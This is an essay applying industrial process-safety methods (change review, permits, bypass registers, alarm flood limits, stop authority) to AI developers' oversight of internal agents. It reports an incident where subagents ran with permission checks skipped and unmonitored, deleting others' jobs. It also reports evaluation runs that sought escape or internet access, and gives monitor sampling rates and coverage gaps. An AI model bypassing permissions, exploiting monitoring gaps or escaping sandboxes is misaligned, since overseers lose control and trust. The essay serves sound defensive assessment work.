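One objection is that a procedure designed for refineries would bring an AI developer to a halt. A plant might log a few hundred changes between audits, and a software company can make that many in a day. If a developer makes 1,000 changes a day and three people spend half an hour on each, the reviews take 1,500 hours a day, which is the work of nearly 190 full-time reviewers. Delaying a security fix can also be dangerous. And if the procedure takes two weeks for trivial changes, people will learn to avoid it, and the company will know less about its changes than before.

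But neither the CSB nor OSHA expects a plant to examine every change in the same depth. If only 1% of those 1,000 changes need a meeting of three people, the work takes 15 person-hours a day, or about two full-time reviewers. The other 99% can go through automatic checks. Anthropic already automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Its 2024 security plans, which it described as non-binding, had called for the security team to review infrastructure changes, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). It would be sensible for software to check every change and pass the risky ones to people.

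The difficult part is deciding which changes are risky. One workable rule is to require human review of any change that would let an agent do more or make it harder for people to see or stop what agents do. A wording correction on an internal website would pass automatically, but the change to the monitor threshold in the earlier example would need review, even though it alters only one number. The rule will sometimes sort a change wrongly, so auditors should regularly sample the changes that nobody reviewed. The rule also doesn't address small changes that look harmless individually but together gradually weaken several controls.

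For urgent repairs, a developer could let the person on call act first, then require a review within a day. The deadline has to be firm, given what happened with the late review at Geismar.

Anthropic's experience with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, shows that the volume of changes can overwhelm reviewers. It also shows that a leading developer can suspend an important class of changes for about a month and remain a leading developer. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required each repaired one to pass a new certification before going back into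 training.

The freeze did not completely solve the problem. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long. A company that scales its reviews to the risk therefore also has to check the quality of those reviews, or hurried people may approve the 1% that reaches them.

### A waiting period for much stronger models

The largest change a developer has to manage is probably letting a much more capable model help build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for frontier developers that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before such a model is used this way. A fixed wait would give staff time to test the finished model instead of relying on tests of older checkpoints, and would remove much of the pressure to shorten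 the review. An outsider could also verify the wait more easily than the quality of a hazard analysis, because the check needs only two dates and a reliable record of when the model was first used. If the law applied to every frontier developer, a careful company would lose less ground to its competitors by waiting.

A waiting period does not guarantee a review, however. The mill at Longview had ten months between the first inspection and the failure of its tank, and did not make the repairs. A waiting period would be more useful if the law also specified which tests a developer had to complete during it and who could extend it.

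Legislators would also have to define "much stronger". Model 2 might have fallen below the threshold on one of Anthropic's measures and above it on another, and a developer would have an incentive to choose the measure that let it proceed. A developer could also release a series of slightly better models internally and never trigger the wait. To prevent this, the law could compare each new model with the last one that completed the full review, rather than with the one just before it.

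## Permissions and exceptions

Management of change mostly covers lasting alterations to a plant, but much dangerous work leaves the plant unaltered. A contractor might weld a bracket next to a solvent pipe, or a technician might switch off an alarm for an hour to replace its sensor. Plants control such jobs with permits and keep a list of every disabled safeguard. An AI developer makes a similar decision whenever it gives an agent access to a sensitive system or lets one run without the usual checks.

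### Permits, operating limits and bypasses

A permit to work is a signed document that allows a crew to do one dangerous job, in one place, for a limited time. OSHA's hot work permit is one kind, and plants use others for entering tanks or opening pipes. Suppose a crew has to replace a section of pipe. The supervisor of that part of the plant works out what could go wrong, has operators lock the valves on both sides, checks that the pipe is empty, and signs the permit. The crew reads it and signs too. If the job runs past the end of the shift, the incoming supervisor has to check the valves again before extending the permit. Someone inspects the finished work before the operators unlock the valves.

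Operators can use their own judgment until a process reaches its safe operating limit. For example, a reactor might normally run between 80°C and 100°C and have an upper limit of 120°C. At 105°C the operator can adjust the cooling as they see fit, but at 120°C they have to follow a set response, such as stopping the feed. Anyone who wants to run the reactor above 120°C needs a management of change review first.

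Some limits are enforced by an interlock, an automatic device that stops equipment or keeps it from starting when conditions are unsafe. Staff sometimes have good reasons to bypass an interlock. They may need to replace its sensor, or to carry out start-up steps that it blocks because it was designed for normal temperatures and flows. The plant lists these exceptions in a bypass register. A complete entry gives the device, the reason, the person who authorized the bypass, the substitute protection, the time the bypass ends, and the person who must restore and test the device.

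During a two-hour sensor replacement on a storage tank, an operator might substitute for the interlock by watching a separate gauge and closing the inlet valve by hand when the tank is 80% full. This is usually weaker than the interlock and takes the operator's full attention. One operator probably can't watch four gauges at once, so a supervisor has to review all the open bypasses before approving another.

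### The Bayer CropScience explosion

In August 2008, staff at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, were restarting a unit that made the insecticide methomyl. It had been out of service for a long time while the company upgraded the unit's control system and replaced a pressure vessel, the residue treater. Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion* reports that the company was under pressure to resume production, and that the restart began before staff had finished the equipment checks, the pre-startup safety review and the computer calibration.

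During the restart, staff departed from the written procedures and bypassed safety devices meant to prevent a runaway reaction, which heats itself and keeps accelerating. On the evening of August 28, pressure began to rise in the 4,500-gallon residue treater, and the control room sent two employees to investigate. They were near the treater when it exploded at about 10:35 p.m. One died of injuries sustained at the scene, and the other died 41 days later. Solvent sprayed out and burned for more than four hours, and the local emergency director advised more than 40,000 residents to shelter in place. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) attributes the accident to the departures from procedure, including the bypasses.

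When staff bypass an interlock, people have to do its job, and the people at Institute were poorly equipped to do it. The CSB found too little operator training on the new control system and too little technical expertise in the control room. Some equipment was missing or malfunctioning, valves were misaligned, and nobody had evaluated several temporary changes. The board's chairperson, Rafael Moure-Eraso, said that adequate training and a comprehensive equipment check beforehand could have prevented the explosion.

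The crew ignored the procedures, but the board found that Bayer had not reviewed and approved them before the start-up. The company's hazard analyses had also missed scenarios in which staff bypass safeguards during a start-up, according to a 2017 CSB summary. So even with a perfect bypass register, a supervisor might have signed the entries without understanding the danger. The board recommended that Bayer's procedures cover every operating mode, including start-up and temporary operations.

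### Setting an agent's limits

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants an agent to find out why 200 test jobs failed on a research cluster, and then to rerun them. The engineer and the cluster's owner could agree on something like a permit:

| Question | Limit for this task |
|---|---|
| What may the agent read? | Records and error logs of the 200 jobs |
| What may it change or delete? | Only jobs that it launched itself |
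| What may it launch? | Reruns of the 200 jobs, and up to five subagents |
| What may it spend? | $500 of computing, including everything its subagents spend |
| Whose credentials does it use? | Its own, which work only on this cluster |
| What needs a person's approval? | Any rerun that costs more than $50 |
| What may its subagents do? | Read the logs; they may not launch or delete anything |
| When does the permission end? | At 6 p.m., or earlier if the agent finishes |

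The row on changing and deleting usually matters most. In an engineering article on containing agents, Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to production systems. Read access still carries risk, because an agent that can read a password may be able to use it. For cyber evaluations, Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to keep the keys to its models out of the test environment.

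The developer should set the spending limit for the whole task rather than for each agent. If an agent may start ten subagents and each of those may start ten more, there can be 111 agents after two rounds. With a separate limit of $500 each, they could spend $55,500 in total.

An agent that uses an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can, and its actions are logged as the engineer's. If many agents share one login, as they did in OpenAI's sandboxes, staff can't easily tell which agent did what, and they can't cut off one without cutting off all of them. Giving each agent its own identity avoids both problems. It also makes the deletion rule in the table enforceable, because the cluster can check who launched a job before letting anyone delete it.

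Subagents should get only the permissions their part of the task requires, and never more than the agent that started them has. The software that launches subagents should enforce this ceiling, because an agent's written instructions can be wrong or out of date. The monitoring has to cover subagents too.

An agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions, even when they are well chosen. Anthropic, commenting on the security frameworks of the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an instruction to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user may have meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. In another example, an agent without access to email finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An approval step for large deletions might catch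 the first problem, but to catch the second, someone would need to have considered what the permissions allow in combination.

### Subagents without permission checks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an incident in which several exceptions coincided. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logging nor its automated offline monitors covered this employee's use of AI.

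The main agent followed legacy instructions and started subagents with the "dangerously skip permissions" option, which let them act without permission checks. The monitors did not cover the subagents either. One subagent deleted a large number of jobs, and according to ai.rud.is, people discovered the problem through that deletion.

Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted other people's by mistake. This is plausible, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm it. An agent that deleted them deliberately could have left the same evidence. If a subagent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, staff might not have noticed.

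Each exception may have had a defensible reason. A company might exempt an employee from logging to protect confidential work, and an engineer might let agents skip permission checks if they can't reach anything important. But together, the two exceptions let agents run on a sensitive cluster without permission checks or monitoring. In an industrial plant, a supervisor who approved a bypass would have had to record the substitute protection. Monitoring is the natural substitute for permission checks, so filling in that entry would have revealed that there was no monitoring.

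*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, connects the incident with the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards, where logging was also off. It recommends keeping logging on whatever happens to the other safeguards. It also suggests recording each agent's task, settings and targets before the agent starts, in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. With such a record, Anthropic would have known the subagents' instructions, though perhaps not why one of them deleted the jobs.

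The company has since introduced blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping permission checks. But its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz argues that although any particular mistake this bad is unlikely, some mistake of this kind is sure to happen. If so, blocking one dangerous option is worthwhile, but the company also needs a way to find the exceptions it has forgotten.

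Some of Anthropic's other changes give its staff less to keep track of. During the security effort that began in April 2026, the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also retired old infrastructure configurations and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. When traffic is blocked by default, someone has to request each exception, and the company can record it then.

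### Measuring exceptions

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its model weights, including two-person approval for access to the weights and hourly reauthentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell how strictly either of these two rules applies. Carlucci and colleagues proposed tracking the number and age of exceptions to sandbox rules, and an assessor could ask for these figures without learning the details of any weakness.

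The number of open exceptions alone can be misleading. Suppose a developer has 40 open exceptions on January 1, with ten each at one, two, three and four months old, so the median age is 2.5 months. Every month, staff open ten new exceptions and close the ten they opened the month before, which are mostly for short tests. The total stays at 40, but the older exceptions remain open.

| Date | Open exceptions | Opened since the last count | Closed since the last count | Median age |
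|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 40 | n/a | n/a | 2.5 months |
| April 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 5.5 months |
| July 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 8.5 months |

The total number of exceptions has stayed stable over six months and staff have closed 60, but they have not closed any of the 30 that were at least two months old in January. A manager who looked only at the count would miss this. If the developer replaces the model behind its agents every three months, it has replaced it at least twice since those 30 exceptions were approved.

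Staff can make an old exception look new by closing it and opening an identical one, so an assessor should count its age from the first approval. The median age doesn't show how old the oldest exception is, so the assessor should ask for that too.

Another useful measure is the share of exceptions with a named owner who must renew or end them. Developers' published frameworks often don't name the owner of access policy, so this is worth asking about. The assessor should check the names against a current staff list. If 36 of 40 exceptions have a named owner but the owners of nine have left or changed teams, the share with a current owner is 27 of 40, or about 68%, rather than 90%.

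The percentage of agents that use shared credentials shows how often staff would struggle to trace an action to one agent or to stop that agent alone. Assessors should give more weight to sensitive systems, because two agents that share a login to a training cluster matter more than a hundred that share one to a documentation site.

An assessor measuring how long a developer takes to revoke access should specify when the timing starts. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labeling vendors obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the access quickly, within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks. The 90 minutes reflect how well staff can withdraw access, while the two weeks depend mostly on detection. An assessor should ask for both times, and could check how well staff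 withdraw access with a drill in which they revoke a test agent's access while its subagents are running. The drill should be timed until the last subagent can no longer act.

All of these measures depend on a complete register, but an exception that comes from old instructions, as in Anthropic's cluster incident, may never be recorded there. As with unlogged changes at a plant, an assessor has to look beyond the register. They could search settings and launch records for agents that run without permission checks, then check what share of those agents the register includes.

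### Approval prompts and productivity

Tighter permissions slow people down, and requiring approval for everything may provide very little oversight. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, since most of the requests may have been fine. The drop in attention is more worrying because it means people are least likely to read the prompts when an agent is doing the most.

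A developer could test whether approvers review requests carefully by occasionally inserting one that would be harmless if approved but that any careful reader would refuse. If approvers accept half of these, the company should assume that its approval step stops only about half of the requests it should, regardless of its written policy.

Anthropic reduced the number of permission prompts by 84% by putting the agent in a sandbox, where it could read files and write within its own workspace without asking but had no network access by default. An engineer who previously answered 100 prompts a day at ten seconds each would then answer 16, and could spend 30 seconds on each while reducing the daily total from about 17 minutes to eight.

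The sandbox works well for writing code, where most activity happens in one folder. It helps less when the task requires acting on a shared system, as with the agents that managed jobs on Anthropic's cluster. Anthropic also uses classifiers on some of its most autonomous internal agents, so that software, rather than a person, examines each action. This avoids prompt fatigue, but a classifier can make mistakes, and people may stop checking its decisions for the same reason they stopped reading prompts.

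Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, warns that flatly refusing to let staff use agents leads to unofficial use with no records and generally no off switch. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the warning is plausible because people also learn to avoid change reviews that take too long.

Approval prompts are hardest to keep on when one person runs many agents. If an engineer starts 20 subagents and each asks for approval five times an hour, the engineer faces 100 prompts an hour, and an option to turn them all off becomes very tempting. A developer can make that option unavailable on sensitive clusters, as Anthropic's new blocking controls appear to do. It also has to give the engineer a workable alternative, such as subagents that can delete only their own jobs and need a person's approval only for irreversible actions.

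## Monitoring and alarm handling

Approval prompts require a person's attention before an agent acts, and monitor alerts usually require it afterward. Both can arrive faster than people can handle them. Engineers in process plants have studied this problem closely, because one or two people in a control room may have to respond to signals from thousands of instruments.

### What makes a signal an alarm

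A signal is an alarm only if someone must respond to it in time to prevent harm. A light showing that a pump is running is just information. But if the pump stops and the operator has ten minutes to start a spare before a vessel overheats, the signal that the pump has stopped is an alarm.

Much of the alarm design in the process industries draws on EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. According to CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), engineers following ISA-18.2 first have to justify each alarm by checking that it is necessary, doesn't duplicate another alarm and won't become a nuisance. If the operator's only response would be to pass a message to someone else, the plant could move the signal to another system. Engineers then rank the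 remaining alarms, normally by how serious the harm would be and how little time the operator has, and give the most urgent ones a distinct color or tone.

The standard also describes ways to reduce repeated alarms. If an alarm sounds when a tank is 80% full and the liquid is sloshing between 79% and 81%, the alarm could go off every few seconds. With a deadband, it resets only once the level has fallen clearly below the limit, say to 77%. With a delay, it sounds only if the level stays high for a set time. An operator who already knows about a problem can also temporarily silence ("shelve") the alarm, though a plant may forbid this for its most important alarms.

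Engineers measure the load on operators by counting alarms. Most guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, because one person can analyze and act on only about that many. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. EEMUA 191 has separate levels for the period after a plant upset. It rates 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with" and more than 100 as very likely to make the operator stop using the alarm system.

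By these standards, much of what AI developers' monitors produce is not an alarm. Researchers can learn a lot about a model from a weekly list of suspicious sessions, but nobody has to act on the list by a set time. An assessor should ask which of a company's alerts come with a required response and a deadline, and count only those as alarms.

### The BP-Husky Toledo refinery fire

On the morning of September 20, 2022, a unit at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, leaked naphtha, a flammable liquid that refineries distill from crude oil. Staff shut that unit down but kept the refinery's main distillation tower running. From about 7:00 a.m., the console that covered both units received alarms almost continuously at or above the rate that defines an alarm flood.

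Shortly before 5:00 p.m., just after the night shift took over, a change in the crude oil feeding the tower brought another burst of alarms. A drum that collected naphtha from the tower began to overfill. At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to send the excess to the refinery's coker gas plant. A vessel there filled up too, and naphtha ran through an open bypass line into the fuel gas mix drum, which normally holds only gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The operator had shelved the two high-level alarms on the vessel that overflowed.

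The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. The refinery had ranked it as high priority and color-coded it, but nobody in the control room radioed the workers outside until 6:17. In that time, the console received 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds. One operator told investigators about feeling overwhelmed.

Supervisors wanted the drum emptied quickly, and workers were told to drain it "as fast as you guys can", according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024). Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened the drum and released the liquid onto the ground, possibly believing it was a mixture of water and amine, a treatment chemical. The liquid was naphtha, and its vapor ignited at 6:46 p.m., killing both men. More than 23,000 pounds of naphtha had escaped, and the day's events caused about $597 million in damage.

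The console recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours from 6:50 a.m., an average of about 52 every ten minutes, which is more than five times the limit. It recorded 281 in the worst ten minutes of the evening. The refinery normally assigned one operator to this console.

Many of the alarms were repeats. Six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 that sounded between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow into the drum. This is plausible, but even without those six alarms, the operators would have faced about 54 every ten minutes, still far above the limit.

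The most frequent alarm indicated where the naphtha was coming from. It signaled high flow from the coker gas plant into the fuel gas drum, and at 6:30 p.m. it went off 22 times in one minute. Investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m., 18 minutes after the fire began. A better system would have combined the repeats into one alarm and displayed the count.

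The same thing had nearly happened in 2019. After the refinery lost steam in cold weather, operators opened the same valve, and naphtha backed up through the same bypass into the same drum. That time, workers drained the liquid into a closed drum and a sewer, and no vapor cloud formed. BP's investigators recommended two actions to stop a different piece of equipment from plugging, but nothing lasting to keep naphtha out of the fuel gas drum. As a result, the refinery still relied on an operator to notice an alarm and respond in 2022.

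BP's own targets gave little warning. On September 19, the console averaged about nine alarms an hour, and it met ISA-18.2's targets in most months of 2022. Monthly averages can hide a very bad day. The flood before the fire lasted nearly 12 hours, about 1.7% of a 30-day month, so an otherwise perfect month would have only slightly exceeded the 1% target for time spent in flood. The CSB therefore recommended that the International Society of Automation add targets for single floods, covering their number, length, alarm count and peak rate.

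The CSB made a similar recommendation to the Ohio Refining Company, which took over the refinery in 2023. The company now analyzes alarm floods daily as well as monthly, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. Whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, the event is listed for the process control team, which must review it and decide on a remedy. The company also reviewed which alarms it needs, which significantly improved performance at the console involved in the fire. The board accepted these measures in December 2024 based on information from the company. Its summary gives no new alarm rates, so outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement.

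### Coverage, delay and sampling at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined each agent's actions and reasoning after a session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

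Thirty minutes is fast, but it was measured from the end of the session. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a six-hour session, people may not hear about it until more than six hours later. The runs in Anthropic's evaluation incidents lasted up to about 34 hours, so with a similar system, they could have continued for more than a day before anyone was alerted. A case can also reach a review queue within 30 minutes and then wait there, so an assessor would need to know when someone opened it.

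*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside exercise to estimate how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company monitored as of July 21. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the estimate as roughly 75% to 94%. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 99.9% figure, which was for coding agents, and the company was expanding the system at the time. The gap shows how much a coverage figure depends on which activity is counted in the total.

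Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives different sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic. A monitor examines all output of a certain type from the most common agent tools. Monitors examine 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic, inconsistently. The rate is 0.2% for a broad category of other internal traffic involving tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all took place in this category.

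The effect of a 0.2% sampling rate depends on what is sampled. If the monitor selects whole sessions, it has a one in 500 chance of examining any given bad session. If it selects individual requests to the model, it has about an 86% chance of examining at least one request from a run of 1,000. But that request might look harmless without the rest of the run. An assessor should ask what the company samples and how much of the surrounding record the monitor receives.

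At Anthropic, a second stage filters out likely false positives, and researchers who specialize in controlling AI agents read the remaining agent records, about 50 a week. That number is manageable, and specialists are probably better at judging an odd record than whoever is on call. But if the number stays at 50 as the company's use of agents grows, the agents might be behaving better, or staff might have tuned the filter to produce as many cases as the researchers have time to read.

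Sampling after the fact can't stop an action in progress, and Anthropic has since added a faster system for evaluations. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organizations that test its less restricted models to watch runs continuously, using a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise. If a run exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

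Anthropic checked how several of its safeguards would have handled the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior, and classifiers built for its coding products would have stopped two of the three incidents. New after-the-fact monitors also caught two but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. The tests are useful because they use real failures. However, the monitors' developers already knew what those failures looked like, and the tests ended when the software raised a flag, before anyone had to respond.

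### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behavior it looks for is rare. The share of alerts that are real is

(b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of sessions that are truly bad, c is the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a developer runs one million agent sessions a day and ten of them are bad. Its monitor catches 80% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises eight real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.8% of its alerts are real. Reading every alert at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven full-time reviewers, who would each see less than one real case a day on average.

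| Monitor | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Catches all ten bad sessions | 10 | About 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.01% | 8 | About 100 | 7.4% |
| Original, plus a second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 7.2 on average | About 50 | 12.6% |

Catching every bad session would barely change the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share about ninefold. The second check raises it even more and reduces people's reading to under five hours a day, but it discards nearly one real case a day. If a company publishes only its first monitor's catch rate of 80%, outsiders won't know that people see just 72% of the bad sessions.

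False alarms can make reviewers less attentive, as frequent approval prompts do. A reviewer who has closed 125 harmless alerts for every real one has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. After its reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments, Anthropic began tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer could also have a second reviewer reread a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

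The same arithmetic applies on a much larger scale to Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The four incidents that the search rediscovered consisted of seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts belonged to a serious incident. A person working full time would have needed about 77 years to read all the flagged transcripts at one minute each.

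Anthropic deliberately made the first stage flag broadly, and a false positive used only some computing, so this doesn't mean the stage was badly designed. The same settings would be useless for alarms, because at a rate of 1.9%, the developer with a million sessions a day would get about 19,000 alerts daily. A company needs a sensitive search for investigating past activity and a much more selective monitor for alerting on-call staff. An assessor shouldn't accept the results of one as evidence for the other.

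### Alerts that nobody has to act on

Developers can speed up a monitor more easily than they can speed up the people who respond to its alerts. Suppose a monitor flags a harmful run 30 minutes after it begins, late in the evening. Nobody sees the alert until someone arrives at work nine hours later. That person takes an hour to understand it and two more to find a manager willing to stop the run. By then, the agent has been active for 12.5 hours. A monitor that flagged the run instantly would cut this to 12 hours. Suppose the company instead kept the slower monitor but required an on-call responder to open the alert within 15 minutes. If that person could stop the run after an hour's investigation, the agent would be active for at most an hour and 45 minutes.

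At Toledo, the drum's alarm sounded 36 minutes before the fire. At OpenAI, the on-call staff investigated the June 27 alert and let the run continue. On July 19, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In each case, a faster alarm would have made little difference unless it also changed how people responded.

A developer can make a response compulsory if the rule for each alarm states who is on duty, how soon that person must open the alert, what they must do if they can't explain it, and what happens if they don't answer. The last is easy to forget. If the alert passes to a second person after 15 minutes and the software pauses the agent after 30, an unanswered alarm delays someone's work rather than leaving the agent unsupervised overnight. The rule also depends on whether the responder may halt a run, because without that authority they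 can only pass the message along. Under ISA-18.2, a message that the responder can only pass along would be a poor reason for an alarm.

Automatic blocking stops an action without waiting for a person. It suits evaluations because some events, such as internet access from a sealed test environment, should never occur, and ending a test by mistake does little harm. It would be harder to apply to all internal work. At the false alarm rate in the earlier example, software that ended every flagged session would interrupt about 1,000 harmless tasks a day. Engineers would soon ask for exceptions, which the company would have to track. A sensible compromise is to block automatically where the limits are clear or the possible harm is severe, and to send less certain cases to people.

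Alerts that share a cause should also be grouped. When thousands of agents run the same evaluation, one fault in the environment can set off thousands of alerts at once. The on-call responder needs a single alert that shows how many agents are affected and how quickly that number is growing. As with the repeated alarm at Toledo, the count may be the best evidence of what is wrong.

### What an assessor should measure

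To measure coverage, an assessor needs a count of all agent sessions from a source other than the monitor. Billing or computing records could provide this, since every session uses a model. If those records show 1.2 million sessions and the monitor examined 900,000, coverage is 75%. The assessor should also calculate coverage separately for sensitive systems, because a company could monitor 95% of its sessions overall but only 20% of those on its training clusters.

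As with revoking access, an assessor should measure the time to intervention from the agent's first harmful action as well as from the alert. The slowest response also matters, because the median may not reflect it. If nine responses take ten minutes each and a tenth takes 14 hours, the median is ten minutes.

The number of alerts per reviewer in the busiest hour is more informative than the monthly average. Ten reviewers who share 1,000 alerts spread evenly over an eight-hour day have about five minutes for each. If 600 of those alerts arrive in one hour, they have one minute for each, and that hour is probably when something has gone wrong. The assessor could ask for the peak rate and length of every alert flood in the past quarter, the same measures the CSB wants refineries to record.

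The most informative measure is the share of test alarms that people handle correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic already test monitors with transcripts written to contain harmful behavior, but a test of the organization has to continue until a person acts. The assessor could stage harmless sessions, without telling the reviewers when, and track how people respond to each one. The figures below are invented.

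| Stage | Staged sessions remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Staged across the company's systems | 100 | n/a |
| On a system that the monitor covers | 90 | 90% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 72 | 80% |
| Kept by the second check | 60 | 83% |
| Opened by a person within the deadline | 45 | 75% |
| Handled correctly | 36 | 80% |

People handled only 36 of the 100 sessions correctly, even though no single stage looks disastrous. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be roughly nine percentage points higher or lower. The result also depends on how closely the staged sessions resemble real failures, so a developer should base some of them on its own incidents.

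The assessor can then examine the stages where the numbers fall. Suppose 40 of the 60 alerts that survived the second check arrived during working hours and 20 arrived at night, and reviewers opened 38 of the daytime alerts in time but only seven of the night ones. This developer should improve its night staffing first, because a better monitor would mostly add to the alerts left waiting until morning.

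## Stopping work and learning from near misses

A responder who opens an alert in time still has to decide whether to stop the work. Industrial plants try to settle in advance who has stop authority, which is the recognized power of a named person or role to halt an operation at once without asking permission. A written rule should also list the conditions under which that person must halt the operation, because following a rule is easier to defend than making a judgment call. Anyone who can overrule the stop should be senior, have no stake in the production schedule, and give reasons in writing. Someone also has to confirm that the original problem is gone and approve the restart.

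People are understandably reluctant to use their power to stop work. If an operator shuts down a unit and nothing was wrong, everyone can see the lost production and who caused it, but nobody may ever know when a shutdown has prevented an explosion.

### The explosion at BP Texas City

On the morning of March 23, 2005, shift directors at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, left a meeting with the understanding that the crew would not start up part of a unit that made gasoline ingredients, because they believed its product tanks were full. Nobody told the crew, and a supervisor instructed the operators to go ahead. An explosion that afternoon killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

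BP had already missed other chances to stop. Its practice called for a pre-startup safety review signed by senior managers, but nobody carried one out. When technicians began checking the critical alarms the day before, a supervisor told them there was no time for more checks, then initialed the form to show the checks were complete.

During the startup, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge was faulty and covered only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when there were 158. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, forced open the relief valves and filled a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such discharges. It then shot out of the drum's stack, which was open to the air, and formed a vapor cloud that an idling truck probably ignited. All 15 dead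 were contract workers in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

### Eight earlier releases

The blowdown system dated from the 1950s, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected it to a flare, which burns flammable gas before it can form a cloud. Between 1994 and 2004, the system had eight serious releases.

| Date | What happened | What the company did |
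|---|---|---|
| February 12, 1994 | A different tower overfilled; vapor cloud | Safety investigation |
| February 17, 1994 | Relief valves leaked; vapor cloud | Included in the same investigation |
| February 27, 1994 | Relief valves opened five or six times in four hours; vapor cloud | Logged one discharge of two or three minutes |
| May 8, 1995 | A vent valve stayed open for over 20 hours; vapor cloud | Environmental investigation |
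| October 4, 1998 | The stack caught fire in a storm | Nothing on record |
| January 16, 1999 | Liquid overflowed into the sewer; vapor cloud | Nothing on record |
| July 23, 2000 | The stack burned for five 12-hour shifts | Nothing on record |
| March 25, 2004 | Relief valves opened after a brief power loss; vapor cloud | Environmental record only |

The CSB wrote in its executive summary that the companies had investigated none of these events, but its appendix describes investigations of three, two of them as safety incidents. The 1994 investigation, which came closest to preventing the explosion, produced nine action items, including two that called for a review of the blowdown system. Amoco assigned both to a superintendent, and nobody signed them off as complete.

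The 1995 investigation blamed an operator who had opened a valve while trying to close it. The valve was 30 feet up, and operators worked it from the ground with a chain. Amoco marked "open" and "closed" where the chain came through the deck but left the chain in place. Operators still used the valve to vent the tower into the drum in most startups during the five years before the explosion. They used it again on March 23, less than 40 minutes before the blast.

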